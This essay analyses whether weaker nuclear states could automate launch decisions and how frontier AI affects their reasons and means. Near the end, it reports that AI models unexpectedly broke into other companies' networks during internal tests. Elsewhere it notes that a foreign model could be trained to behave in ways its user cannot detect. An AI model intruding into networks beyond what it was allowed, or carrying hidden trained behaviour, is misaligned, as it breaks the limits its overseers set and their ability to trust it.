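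The opposite mistake is to argue that machines have helped to run nuclear command since the 1950s without starting a war, so learned systems add nothing new. For one thing, the record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The United States had a missile-warning radar working in Greenland by 1960. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been the same in each of the 66 years since then, and *p* is that chance, the probability of getting through all of them is

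(1 − *p*)⁶⁶

This stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 4.4%, so the record isn't enough to confidently rule out a risk of 4% a year, which would be appalling.

The record also comes from decades of experience with machines that use fixed thresholds, so analysts can't use it to estimate a trained classifier's error rate or predict how a language model will answer.

The problems that carry over from older systems mostly involve people and how systems are connected. A language model could pass on simulated data as if it were real, much as NORAD's displays did in 1979, and officers might trust it too much after years without a mistake. Language models also bring new problems.

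### Signs that a text has mixed its categories

Most writers who mix these categories give themselves away in the wording. Some signs to look for:

- A legal clause becomes a piece of equipment. In May 2026 a newsletter, IS IT PROPAGANDA? (2026), in *Dead Hand vs. Dead Man's Switch*, discussed the constitutional amendment under the heading "What North Korea Just Built". It contrasted the amendment with Perimeter, which checks several kinds of sensor before it acts. But a constitution wouldn't list a machine's sensors even if the machine existed.

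- The writer uses "automated" and "delegated" as if they meant the same thing. CSIS described the 2022 law as a commitment to "automation of command and control at lower levels of authority". Lower levels of authority are made up of people. If they decide, the state has delegated the decision, and if a machine decides, their level doesn't matter.

- A metaphor takes the place of a mechanism. International Business Times UK's *Launch to Whom?* reported that people were calling the North Korean policy a "nuclear dead man's switch". On a train, such a switch applies the brakes when the driver lets go, whatever the reason. A nuclear version would fire if Kim died in his sleep, whereas the 2022 clause requires an attack by hostile forces.

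- "May" turns into "should" or "must". The Institute for the Study of War writes in its analysis that the chairman "should" delegate nuclear authority, but its own table of the clauses has "may". An option that Kim might never use then looks like a settled arrangement.

- Possible uses turn into a count of systems. Reiner and Wehsener judged that about 39% of the 99 American command systems they had identified could plausibly use deep learning, and extended this to "93-plus" systems overall. That total fits the highest estimate they cite for the size of the network, 240 systems. With the lowest, 107, it would be about 42. They are careful to add that no designer had told them of any intention to use deep learning, a caveat that is easy to lose when someone else repeats the number.

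- Evidence about one technology supports a claim about another, as it would if a writer cited the language models' war games to show that Perimeter is likely to fire.

A report with one of these faults may still be right about the danger. For example, CSIS warned that the 2022 law could make a crisis less stable, and that warning holds whether a machine or an officer would act after Kim's death.

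## What weaker nuclear states could build

A law can't show whether a state has automated any part of a nuclear launch, but the state's equipment limits what it could automate. North Korea and Pakistan could both build the logic of a dead hand from cheap parts. The sensors that feed it, the links that carry its order, and the missiles would be much harder, since most of the missiles travel on trucks and need crews. Running a language model is easier than any of that. Iran often comes up in the same debates. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, does not count Iran among the nine nuclear-armed states, so it has no nuclear launch to automate.

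### What each technology needs

| Need | Rule-based retaliation | Signal processing for warning | Machine-learning decision support | Language model as adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Explosion detectors and link monitors | Radars or infrared satellites | Radars, satellites or cameras | None of its own |
| Protected communications | From the leadership to the missiles, and able to survive an attack | From the sensors to the command post | From the sensors to the staff | None, if it stands alone |
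| Weapons that fire on a remote signal | Only if no crew takes part | No | No | No |
| Computing | Almost none | Ordinary processors | A few graphics chips | One large server |
| Data | None | Measurements of noise and background | Many labelled examples | None, if someone else has trained it |
| Testing | A rehearsal of the whole chain | Years of tracking real launches | Very large numbers of realistic cases | Repeated questions about realistic crises |

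The rules reported for Perimeter are simple enough to run on a basic microcontroller. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, a study of the ways Kim Jong Un could pass on a launch order, argues that all-out retaliation requires only the ability to detect an attack that warrants a nuclear response and a one-way link to send the launch order. Both are hard to guarantee under attack, and better software does little for a state with poor sensors.

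### North Korea

Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 90. Han's *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) gives a range of 60 to 100 weapons, with capacity for another 7 to 18 a year. Part of that capacity is a new enrichment plant with about 4,600 centrifuges. According to an estimate in 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026), the plant could produce 100 to 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. That would be enough for four to eight weapons at 25 kilograms each, the international inspectors' rule of thumb.

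North Korea's missiles are overwhelmingly land-based. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) describes road-mobile missiles of every range, from short to intercontinental. The two newest intercontinental types in service use solid fuel, but the two before them use liquid fuel, as does the medium-range Nodong, which has more than 100 launchers. Kristensen and Korda think none of the submarine-launched missiles is operational. Endtime's *North Korea Tactical Nuke Drill* reports hints that a missile was fired from a silo in a March 2023 exercise.

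It is unclear whether North Korea keeps its warheads apart from its missiles. Cheon (2019), a South Korean army officer, thought separate storage highly likely in *DPRK’S NC3 SYSTEM*, and cites an account in which a Communist Party body holds the warheads in peacetime and a special unit takes them to the missiles in wartime. Narang and Panda (2017), in *Command and Control in North Korea*, thought the weapons might not even be assembled in peacetime. But 38 North's 2026 article says most of the warheads are almost certainly mounted on at least 10 intercontinental missiles and a similar number of intermediate-range ones.

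The older judgements are inferences, which Cheon drew from Kim's distrust of his commanders and Narang and Panda drew from the state of the technology in 2017. The newer one is also open to question, because Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence that North Korea has an operational warhead for an intercontinental missile. In *What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance*, Panda (2026) describes Kim's warhead inspection in late November 2026 as his most significant since 2023. Such an inspection can't show how many other warheads are already on missiles.

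#### Sensors

North Korea's ground radars can scan the whole Korean peninsula, according to the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper*. They are part of the air-defence network, and detecting an aircraft is easier than predicting where a ballistic missile will land. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea's Airborne Early Warning Aircraft* (2025) identified a transport plane with a large radar dome on its back at Pyongyang's airport in March 2025. Later that month, state media showed Kim aboard what seemed to be such an aircraft, according to The Washington Times (2025). The air force has since displayed one at its 80th anniversary, according to Majumdar and Udoshi in *North Korea's air force displays new capabilities*.

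An airborne radar can detect targets behind hills that block radars on the ground. But some experts cited in The Korea Daily's *North Korea nears completion of first airborne early warning aircraft* doubt that a radar on an ordinary cargo plane would work well as a warning system, and Stars and Stripes (2025) describes North Korea's aerial surveillance as far behind its rivals'. A single aircraft also can't keep watch continuously, because it has to land.

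In November 2023 North Korea said it had put its first military reconnaissance satellite, Malligyong-1, into orbit. A satellite in low orbit passes over any one place for only a few minutes at a time. Missile warning needs infrared sensors that watch the same area constantly, which usually means several satellites in high orbits. Even South Korea and Japan, which are far richer and receive American data, have struggled to assess North Korean launches as they happened, and in 2023 neither planned to build a satellite system for constant monitoring, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

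#### Command links

Former North Korean officers told South Korean researchers that the army relied mostly on telephones, and otherwise mainly on radio and couriers. Cheon reports that, as of 2019, only the general staff and the corps headquarters seemed to have computerised command systems. Cheon expects that buried fibre-optic cable connects the supreme command to the missile bases and the sites from which launchers disperse. Launchers that have driven away from the cable need radio, which, unlike the cable, an enemy can jam.

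When North Korea reorganised its missile forces in 2014, it said it had automated the launch systems and unified command. "Automated" could mean anything from a computer that runs pre-launch checks to a remotely operated launcher, and Cheon gives no technical details.

The evidence for a working command network is better. In April 2024 North Korea held its first drill of a control system it calls the "nuclear trigger", according to AFP's *Kim oversees North Korea's first 'nuclear trigger' drills* (2024). Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Threatening the South with a 'Nuclear Trigger'* describes the system as a link between the button in Kim's office and tactical nuclear units on three fronts. Han thinks such exercises demonstrate advanced skill in command and in authenticating orders. But Kim was alive and in charge at the 2024 drill, so it showed little about what the units would do without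 him.

Political control may slow North Korea's missile units. A source told The Washington Times (2024) that officers can't use their initiative without a political officer's agreement, and that a separate security officer makes sure units don't aim at Pyongyang. The newspaper concluded that these controls probably cancel some of the speed gained from solid-fuel missiles.

A copy of Perimeter would also be poorly suited to one of the attacks Kim has most reason to fear. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so a South Korean strike on the leadership would be conventional and leave no radioactivity. A system that required a nuclear explosion would not respond to it. If that requirement were removed, the system would rely mainly on the loss of communication links, which jamming or conventional bombing can also cause. With the invented failure rates from the Perimeter example, relying on the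 links alone would raise the chance of a false trigger from 1 in 100,000 crises to 1 in 100.

#### Machine learning

North Korea publicises AI in its weapons. In September 2026 Kim Jong Un called for AI and automation in weapons modernisation (Reddy 2026, *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*). After a missile test in early October, Kim's sister said that AI let the missile change course at low altitude and that there was "no way to avoid" it, while South Korea's defence ministry said that the allies could have intercepted it (AFP 2026, *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI*). Two weeks later state media announced an AI-equipped torpedo, the Zam-2.0, but released no pictures of it (Sokolin 2026, *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*).

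A change of course is weak evidence of machine learning, because missiles with fixed guidance equations can manoeuvre too. In March 2025, state media also showed what they called AI-powered drones hitting ground targets. That claim is more plausible, because software that recognises a vehicle in a camera image is now widely available. All of these systems steer a weapon that someone has already launched, and do not assess an attack or decide whether to launch one.

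### Pakistan

Pakistan has about 170 warheads, 126 land-based launchers and 36 aircraft with a probable nuclear role, by Kristensen and Korda's count. All of the launchers are mobile. Their missiles range from the Nasr, which flies about 70 kilometres and is meant for use against invading troops, to the Shaheen-II, which can reach 2,000 kilometres. The 24 Ghauri launchers carry a liquid-fuelled missile derived from North Korea's Nodong. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, point out that the time needed to fuel it makes it more vulnerable to attack than the newer solid-fuel missiles.

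The evidence for separate warhead storage is stronger for Pakistan than for North Korea. Samar Mubarik Mund, who once ran the complex that builds Pakistan's missiles, said in 2013 that the country stores each warhead in three or four parts at three or four locations and assembles it "only at the eleventh hour". In their 2026 survey, Kristensen and Korda also describe the warheads as stored away from the launchers. People must therefore collect and assemble the parts before any computer could launch a Pakistani nuclear missile.

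Pakistan's National Command Authority, a body of ministers and commanders chaired by the prime minister, decides on nuclear use. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, controls the movement of all nuclear forces and transmits the decision through its own command network. Almost nothing is public about the cables, radios or codes in that network. Narang and Panda describe control as centralised in peacetime but expect it to loosen in a crisis, when short-range weapons may go to army units in the field. It is unclear whether anything would then physically stop a unit from firing without an order.

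Pakistan's air force flies Swedish-made Erieye radar aircraft and operates a network of ground radars. These can help detect incoming aircraft and missiles, but Pakistan has no known missile-warning satellites. The air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, but no public evidence connects the centre's work to nuclear command.

Pakistan's nuclear doctrine is hard to turn into an automatic trigger. The country's short-range nuclear weapons are meant to deter a conventional invasion. Khalid Kidwai, the retired general who ran the Strategic Plans Division, described the feared Indian plan as an attack by eight or nine brigades within two to four days. An automatic trigger would have to establish that the army was about to lose, which depends on reports from the front, estimates of reserves and a judgement about what India wants.

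Conventional fighting could also trigger a simple rule. In May 2025 Indian missiles struck several Pakistani bases, including Nur Khan, next to Rawalpindi, where the army has its headquarters. A monitor that treated a lost communications link with such a base as a sign of nuclear attack could have given a false alarm. Accounts of how Pakistan's leaders responded conflict. The prime minister reportedly convened the National Command Authority on 10 May, but the defence minister later said that the meeting never happened.

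### India

India has more of the parts, though it needs them less. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has about 190 warheads, 88 land-based launchers and 48 aircraft. India has long been thought to store its warheads separately from its launchers, but it now keeps some missiles in sealed canisters and may have begun sending about a dozen warheads to sea on one submarine. Both steps would make a quick launch easier. India has also built Swordfish, a long-range missile-defence radar that can track ballistic missiles. In 2022, its defence ministry presented 75 AI products for military use.

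India has also promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so its plans depend on surviving an attack. Narang and Panda place it among the states that can accept a failure resulting in no launch. If India wanted to automate retaliation, policy would probably be a bigger obstacle than equipment.

### Missiles on trucks

Perimeter's command rockets could launch Soviet missiles from their silos because people had already fuelled, armed and aimed them. With a road-mobile missile, most of that work still lies ahead when the crisis begins:

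1. Bring the warhead from its store and fit it to the missile.
2. Drive the launcher out of its shelter to a firing position.
3. Fuel the missile, if it uses liquid fuel that the crew hasn't already loaded.
4. Raise the missile and enter the target data.
5. Fire.

A radio receiver wired to the launcher could carry out the last step, and perhaps part of the fourth. The receiver couldn't put a warhead on a missile or drive a truck out of a tunnel. Self-driving vehicles might eventually do some of the driving, but neither North Korea nor Pakistan is known to have an unmanned nuclear launcher.

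A machine could therefore launch a mobile missile only if a crew had prepared it, raised it and left it waiting. A crew could do this for a short time in a crisis, but satellites and drones can easily find a missile standing in the open, and avoiding detection is the main reason to put missiles on trucks. A few silos would remove the problem, so building silos in North Korea would be stronger evidence of an automated launch system than any speech about AI.

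For most of these missiles, then, the most a machine could do is send an order that people carry out. The crews are a real safeguard, though a weaker one than they seem. Suppose a system sends a false order to ten crews, each of which has an 80% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one obeys is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

One launch may be enough to start a nuclear war. Crews with the same training and the same false information would probably not decide independently, which lowers the chance that at least one of them launches. If they all made the same choice, that chance would fall to 20%.

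### How much time a warning gives

A ballistic missile launched at 45 degrees over a short distance *R* takes roughly

t = √(2R/g)

to arrive, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the minute or so that the engine burns, but it is accurate enough to show the problem.

| Path | Distance | Approximate flight time |
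|---|---|---|
| The range of a Nasr | 70 km | 2 minutes |
| Seoul to Pyongyang | 195 km | 3 minutes |
| Delhi to Islamabad | 690 km | 6 minutes |

Detection, confirmation, a call to the leaders and their decision must all happen within six minutes, and radar may not start tracking the missile until it has climbed for a minute.

Such short times are a weak reason to automate the decision, because the launch itself takes longer. Suppose that leaders need five minutes to decide and crews need an hour to fit the warheads, drive out and raise the missiles. A machine that decided instantly would cut the total from 65 minutes to 60, and the attack would still arrive about 54 minutes before the first missile was ready. For a state in this position, warning is useful mainly for getting leaders into shelters, telling launchers to scatter and passing authority to someone else.

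Once crews have armed solid-fuel missiles and are waiting beside them, they might be able to launch within minutes, so faster assessment could let them fire before the missiles are destroyed. Automated warning would therefore be most useful during a crisis, when a false alarm would also be most dangerous.

Radar also can't show whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and better software can't change that. India, Pakistan and North Korea all field missiles that can carry either. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It was in Pakistani airspace for less than four minutes before it crashed. No warhead exploded and no one died. Pakistan's military tracked the missile and did not retaliate. A fixed rule to retaliate against any incoming missile would have treated this accident as an attack.

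### A language model on one server

An open model is one whose developers publish its parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, which has 671 billion. The memory needed to hold a model is the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. At 4 bits, that is

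671 billion × 4 / 8 ≈ 336 billion bytes, or 336 gigabytes

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the parameters | 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,342 GB | 17 |
| 8 | 671 GB | 9 |
| 4 | 336 GB | 5 |

Storing each parameter in fewer bits rounds it off, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 336 of the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, leaving 304 gigabytes for the text it is working on. Such a server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a diesel generator in a bunker could power it, and it needs no internet connection.

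Training a model takes far more chips than running one. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a cluster of about 2,000 chips. One server with eight of the same chips would need about 40 years to do the same training. Sanctions might keep North Korea from assembling a large training cluster, but they are much less likely to stop it from smuggling in eight chips. Newer open models are stronger than V3, and the best of them are only months behind the leading American ones.

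Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division or North Korea's general staff could already have a capable language model to translate intercepted messages, summarise reports or draft options, and the public would be unlikely to hear of it. A foreign model would bring security problems even on a server with no outside connection, because its developers might have trained it to behave in ways the user can't detect.

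A programmer could quickly connect that model to a launch order. But a dead hand run by a language model would need the same sensors, surviving communication links and missile crews as one run by five written rules. It would also need the server, and an inspector could no longer check what would trigger a launch. Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that AI in nuclear command systems is confined mainly to support work, such as maintenance forecasts and training simulators. A server of this kind suits that work far better than it suits a launch system.

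### Orders in a safe

People with very little equipment can do what a dead hand system does. The best-known example is Britain's letters of last resort to the captains of its four missile submarines. Each new prime minister writes them by hand, and officials destroy them unopened when that prime minister leaves office. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, before opening the safe that holds the letter, a captain checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air.

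The letters work because the weapons, the crew and the instructions are all in one place that an enemy can't easily find. One British submarine is always at sea, with about 40 warheads on board. North Korea and Pakistan have nothing similar in service. Their sealed orders would have to go to missile bases on land, which an enemy may be watching. Officers there would also need to know whether they had lost contact because the leader was dead or because a cable had been cut.

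38 North's study sets out five ways in which Kim could arrange for his forces to act without him:

- Automatic: Kim prepares or records an order in advance, and commanders receive it when he fears that an attack is about to remove him.
- Devolution: a named line of successors takes over the decision.
- Delegation: Kim orders a strike and leaves commanders to settle how to carry it out.
- Pre-delegation: commanders may launch if they lose contact with him or he can no longer act.
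- Hybrid: commanders of short-range weapons receive such authority, while Kim keeps control of the long-range ones.

Even the "automatic" arrangement is a sealed order that people carry out. According to the study, it is the closest to North Korea's 2022 law and probably the simplest option for North Korea, and it suits one-man rule because nobody else makes the decision. But it is rigid, because the order names targets chosen in advance and nobody has clear authority to stop the war afterwards.

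Each of the other arrangements requires Kim to trust someone. A successor might put survival ahead of retaliation, and naming one creates a rival. South Korea's spy agency considers his daughter, Ju Ae, the most likely heir, but she is too young to solve the problem soon. Pre-delegating launch authority means trusting generals, whom Kim replaces far more often than his father and grandfather did.

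Even so, North Korea faces pressure to delegate control of short-range weapons. 19FortyFive argues that front-line commanders would quickly lose contact with their superiors in a war with the United States and South Korea, so battlefield nuclear weapons would be of little use unless those commanders had the authority to use them. The study *North Korea's Nuclear Command and Control Estimate* finds that North Korea repeatedly stresses the difference between tactical and strategic weapons, which may be a sign that it will delegate control of tactical weapons and keep strategic ones under central control.

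The best argument for automating the launch order is that a machine can't be disloyal. A ruler who fears his generals might prefer a machine that sends the order under fixed conditions over an officer who holds sealed instructions. But if the missiles are on trucks, officers still have to arm, drive and raise them. Kim Jong Un would be trusting officers to carry out the order instead of trusting one to give it. With the machine, no one person could stop the whole force from launching, but he could get much of the same effect by giving sealed orders to several bases and splitting the codes between the units that hold the warheads and the units that hold the missiles.

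Nobody can cancel sealed orders once contact is lost, a problem Cheon raises with ships and submarines sent out with a target and a time already set. A central system could withdraw its order as long as its links worked, but it is meant for situations in which they have failed.

### What each state could field

In the table, "fielded" means there is public evidence of equipment in service. "Feasible" means the state probably has all the necessary parts. "Doubtful" means at least one important part is missing or unproven. "Out of reach" means an important part is missing and the state could not supply it within a few years without major foreign help.

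| Technology | North Korea | Pakistan | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system that sends a launch order | Feasible: simple logic, probable buried cables and a rehearsed command network, but no known test without Kim | Feasible: a central command body with its own network, but no public sign of an automatic order | Feasible: a larger technical base, though its no-first-use policy reduces the need |
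| Rule-based system that fires missiles without crews | Doubtful: nearly all launchers are mobile, with only hints of a silo | Doubtful: all land-based launchers are mobile, and the warheads are in storage | Doubtful: most warheads are probably in storage, though canisters could change this |
| Signal processing for radar | Fielded: air-defence radars cover the peninsula, but their ability to assess missile attacks is unproven | Fielded: ground radars and Erieye aircraft, with the same uncertainty about missiles | Fielded: Swordfish tracks ballistic missiles |
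| Signal processing for constant satellite warning | Out of reach: one claimed reconnaissance satellite, in low orbit | Out of reach: no known warning satellites | Doubtful: India builds and launches its own satellites, but has none known to give missile warning |
| Machine learning that sorts images for analysts | Feasible: the software is widely available, and state media have shown AI-guided drones | Feasible: the air force has had an AI centre since 2020 | Feasible: the defence ministry has presented dozens of military AI products |
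| Machine learning that identifies a nuclear attack | Doubtful: weak sensors and no data on real attacks | Doubtful: few minutes of warning and no data on real attacks | Doubtful: better radar, but no data on real attacks |
| Open language model as a staff adviser | Feasible: one smuggled server would be enough | Feasible: one server would be enough | Feasible: one server would be enough |

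## Whether frontier AI changes a weaker state's reasons or means to automate

North Korea and Pakistan could already program a dead hand, but they lack much of the equipment it would need. Frontier AI could affect their choices by supplying something they lack or by making them feel vulnerable enough to accept risks they used to refuse.

### What stood in the way before

One way to separate these effects is to identify the obstacles to each choice a weaker nuclear state could make before frontier AI, then check whether frontier AI removes them. If a government could have done the same thing in 1985 and chose not to, a better language model isn't the reason it would do so now.

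| Choice | Main obstacles before frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Rule-based system that sends a launch order | Poor sensors, fragile links, fear of a false trigger |
| Missiles that fire without crews | Launchers on trucks, warheads in storage |
| Pre-delegation | The leader's distrust of commanders |
| More warheads and launchers | Fissile material, factories and money |
| Leaving the decision to the leader alone | The risk that an attack kills the leader or cuts the links |

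Frontier AI changes a weaker state's means of automating when the state itself has it, and its reasons for automating when an adversary has it. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a study of the United States, China and Russia by the Washington research institute CNAS, similarly separates AI inside nuclear command systems from AI's effects on the nuclear balance and from the danger that AI-enabled conventional weapons draw nuclear forces into a war.

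### Writing and checking the software

A competent programmer could have turned the rules reported for Perimeter into working code in a few weeks in 1985, and a programmer with an open model could probably do it in an afternoon now. Pranay Vaddi, who used to run arms control policy at the US National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a government could have let a computer run its nuclear war plan "a while ago, really, without AI".

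Checking such a program isn't much harder. Suppose it has five yes-or-no inputs, five stages and a timer that counts from 0 to 60 minutes. It can then be in at most

32 × 5 × 61 = 9,760

different states, and a laptop can test all of them in seconds. Larger programs are another matter. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification says. The proof took about 20 person-years. AI that writes such proofs could greatly reduce that cost for the encryption and message-handling software in a command network.

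Frontier AI removes only a small obstacle. A proof can show that the program is correct, but not that an explosion followed by silence means an American attack. Cheaper software therefore makes rule-based retaliation at most slightly more likely.

### Cheaper warning

Poor sensors are a much bigger obstacle, and AI can partly make up for them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an Iran-linked user of its Claude models. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that this user had built software to track American naval forces from public information. The material included ship and aircraft transponder identifiers, queries for commercial satellite images and a list of websites that reveal naval movements. With such tools, a small team can now do work that once needed an intelligence agency.

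This kind of surveillance can show that ships and aircraft are gathering, perhaps days before an attack, but it is nearly useless for detecting the attack itself. If a commercial satellite photographs a missile base once an hour and a missile's engine burns for two minutes, the chance that a photograph catches the launch is 2/60, or about 3%. The image would also have to reach the buyer before the missile landed. In a war, the company might not sell its images, and ships can switch off their transponders.

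A trained classifier could check the images for unusual activity, but Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to safe use. Software trained on images of a base in peacetime will flag almost everything in a crisis as unusual, whether or not anyone plans to attack.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, is more optimistic in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). He thinks AI could combine sensor readings with records of earlier launches and intelligence on an adversary's readiness, and that the added risk of false alarms is probably modest. But he is writing about the United States, which has infrared satellites and decades of launch records, neither of which a classifier can give Pakistan.

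Early notice of a build-up gives a leader time to find shelter, scatter the launchers and pass authority to deputies. This makes pre-delegation during a crisis more likely and reduces the need for a machine to decide in the last few minutes.

### A machine in the leader's place

Unlike a rule-based system, a language model could read incoming reports and try to judge whether a vague condition holds, such as "danger" to North Korea's command system or the coming defeat of Pakistan's army.

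Long describes how automation might appeal to a ruler who wants assured retaliation but won't delegate or name an heir. He calls Perimeter an "algorithmic form of pre-delegation", which the Soviet Union built because it had neither a clear line of succession nor trust between its civilian leaders and its military. A ruler in the same position today might want an AI successor trained to decide as he would have. Long thinks it is an open question whether anyone could build one, and puts the idea at the extreme end of the range of risk.

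Peter W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that no political leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life, and that autocrats are the least likely to do so. By contrast, the political scientist James Johnson, whose work Clingendael Spectator summarises, thinks autocracies that have centralised control and worry about the survival of their weapons tend towards riskier automation.

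Part of this disagreement is about timing. Singer's argument is convincing for a leader who is alive and able to choose, but Long's imitation would take over only after the leader's death, so he would give up nothing while alive. He would still have to build it in his lifetime, however, and anyone who could alter its instructions or make it register him as dead could start a nuclear war. A leader who distrusts his generals would therefore have to trust the engineers who build the imitation. He also couldn't test whether it would make the same decision about nuclear use as he would, because he has never made that decision.

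For such a ruler, frontier AI removes a real obstacle and so encourages automation, though not the rule-based kind. There is no public evidence that any state is trying this. A model that only advises a living leader is far easier to field and transfers no authority to a machine.

### Finding mobile launchers

As for a weaker state's reasons to automate, the main worry is that AI will help a stronger adversary find weapons that used to be safe because they were hidden. This worry predates today's models. The World Economic Forum (2018) quoted the RAND researcher Edward Geist's warning that a surveillance system able to see everything might convince a rival that it could lose its means of retaliation in a first strike. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a state in this position might feel it has to use its weapons before it loses them.

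A truck-mounted missile launcher survives by moving. If it drives at 30 kilometres an hour after a satellite photographs it, half an hour later it could be anywhere within 15 kilometres, an area of about 700 square kilometres. After ten minutes, the area is only about 80 square kilometres. If software analyses the photograph immediately and saves those 20 minutes, the attacker has a ninth as much ground to search. Roads and mountains change the figures, but faster analysis still reduces the search area.

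Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an attacker would have to track all the mobile launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons and wait for the weapons to arrive while the launchers kept moving. AI shortens the time needed for analysis but not the weapons' flight time. If an attacker has a chance *p* of finding and destroying each of *n* launchers, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying them all is *pⁿ*.

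| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 126 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1 in 580,000 |
| 95% | 60% | 1 in 640 |
| 99% | 90% | 28% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 88% |

Pakistan has about 126 land-based launchers. North Korea has ten nuclear-armed intercontinental missiles that threaten American cities, at the low end of 38 North's estimate. A modest improvement in tracking could therefore greatly weaken North Korea's deterrent against the United States while barely affecting Pakistan's. The outcomes for individual launchers would probably not be independent, since a decoy that fools the software once may fool it every time. For a given average success rate, this makes both total success and a large failure more likely, and an attacker couldn't know in advance which to expect.

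The weaker side can also make itself harder to find. The *80,000 Hours* interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* lists decoys, camouflage, tunnels, movement at night and attacks on satellites. Most of these are cheaper than the surveillance systems they are meant to defeat.

The 2026 Iran war gives the best recent evidence. By Singer's account, American and Israeli forces used AI to follow hundreds of thousands of moving parts, and American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran still fired thousands of drones and missiles, as its crews tried to launch hidden weapons before loitering American drones found them. The campaign was impressive, but it wore Iran's forces down over time, whereas a nuclear first strike has to succeed almost completely at the first attempt.

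AI might still make an attempt to disarm North Korea more tempting. Vaddi notes that the United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying a launcher in a forest, but that a conventional weapon already circling nearby could destroy it faster. Vaddi presents this as a way for the United States to keep fewer warheads, but North Korea would see it as a way for the United States to disarm it without using nuclear weapons.

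### Why a dead hand is a poor answer to better tracking

Retaliation requires both a surviving launcher and an order that reaches it:

P(retaliation) = P(a launcher survives) × P(the order arrives)

A dead hand improves only the second factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that an order has a 50% chance of arriving after an attack and that a dead hand would raise this to 90%. The table compares the dead hand with doubling the number of launchers, again assuming that the attacker has to find each one independently.

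| Chance that at least one launcher survives | No change | With a dead hand | With twice as many launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 81% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 18% |

When launchers are hard to find, the dead hand strengthens retaliation far more than extra launchers do. Once better tracking cuts the launchers' chance of survival to 20%, the two help equally, and extra launchers don't add the risk of mistaking an explosion for an American attack. AI that hunts launchers is therefore a reason to build more of them, dig tunnels and buy decoys. It may also be a reason to launch on warning or let commanders fire early, since neither depends on launchers surviving an attack. It is a weak reason to build a system like Perimeter, which waits until after the attack.

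North Korea is producing more weapons, as this reasoning predicts, but its build-up began long before frontier AI. AI also may not make weapons much easier to build. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) finds that simulation, precision manufacturing and specialist nuclear engineering are becoming more widely accessible. Long, however, expects AI-assisted warhead design to benefit mainly the oldest nuclear powers, which have the most test data. Neither wider access to these capabilities nor AI-assisted design provides enriched uranium.

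### Submarines

Submarines have been the standard solution to this problem because they are hard for an attacker to find and destroy. Specialists disagree about how long that will last. Vaddi doesn't think transparent oceans are close. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control who appears in the same discussion, is "profoundly worried". He doubts that anything hundreds of feet long can stay hidden as software gets better at separating faint signals from noise, and he would not rely on submarines staying hidden even for the next five to ten years.

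Horowitz gives physical reasons to doubt McGuire's timetable. Underwater drones have little space for batteries and sensors, and communicate poorly through water. Covering even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take a very large number of sensors. Better pattern recognition doesn't solve any of these problems, so the timetable depends on progress in much more than AI.

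North Korea and Pakistan have no nuclear-armed submarines in regular service, so AI can't yet deprive them of the protection submarines provide. But it could make submarines less attractive to buy. A government that gives up on them has to rely more on its land-based missiles, and would then have more reason to build more missiles, delegate launch authority in advance or set up a dead hand.

### Software flaws and command links

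AI that finds software flaws could also help an adversary block or forge a launch order. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists dangers to prepare for, including attacks through suppliers and new ways of disrupting nuclear command and control. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests (Biddle, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, 2026). The Iran-linked user whose activity Anthropic disrupted had also asked Claude to research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and communications equipment.

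None of these cases involved a nuclear command system, but they make the threat more credible. A leader who believes an adversary is inside the network may doubt that any order will get through. That doubt is a poor argument for a dead hand, because a dead hand sends its order through the same kind of network and has dead links as one of its conditions for launch.

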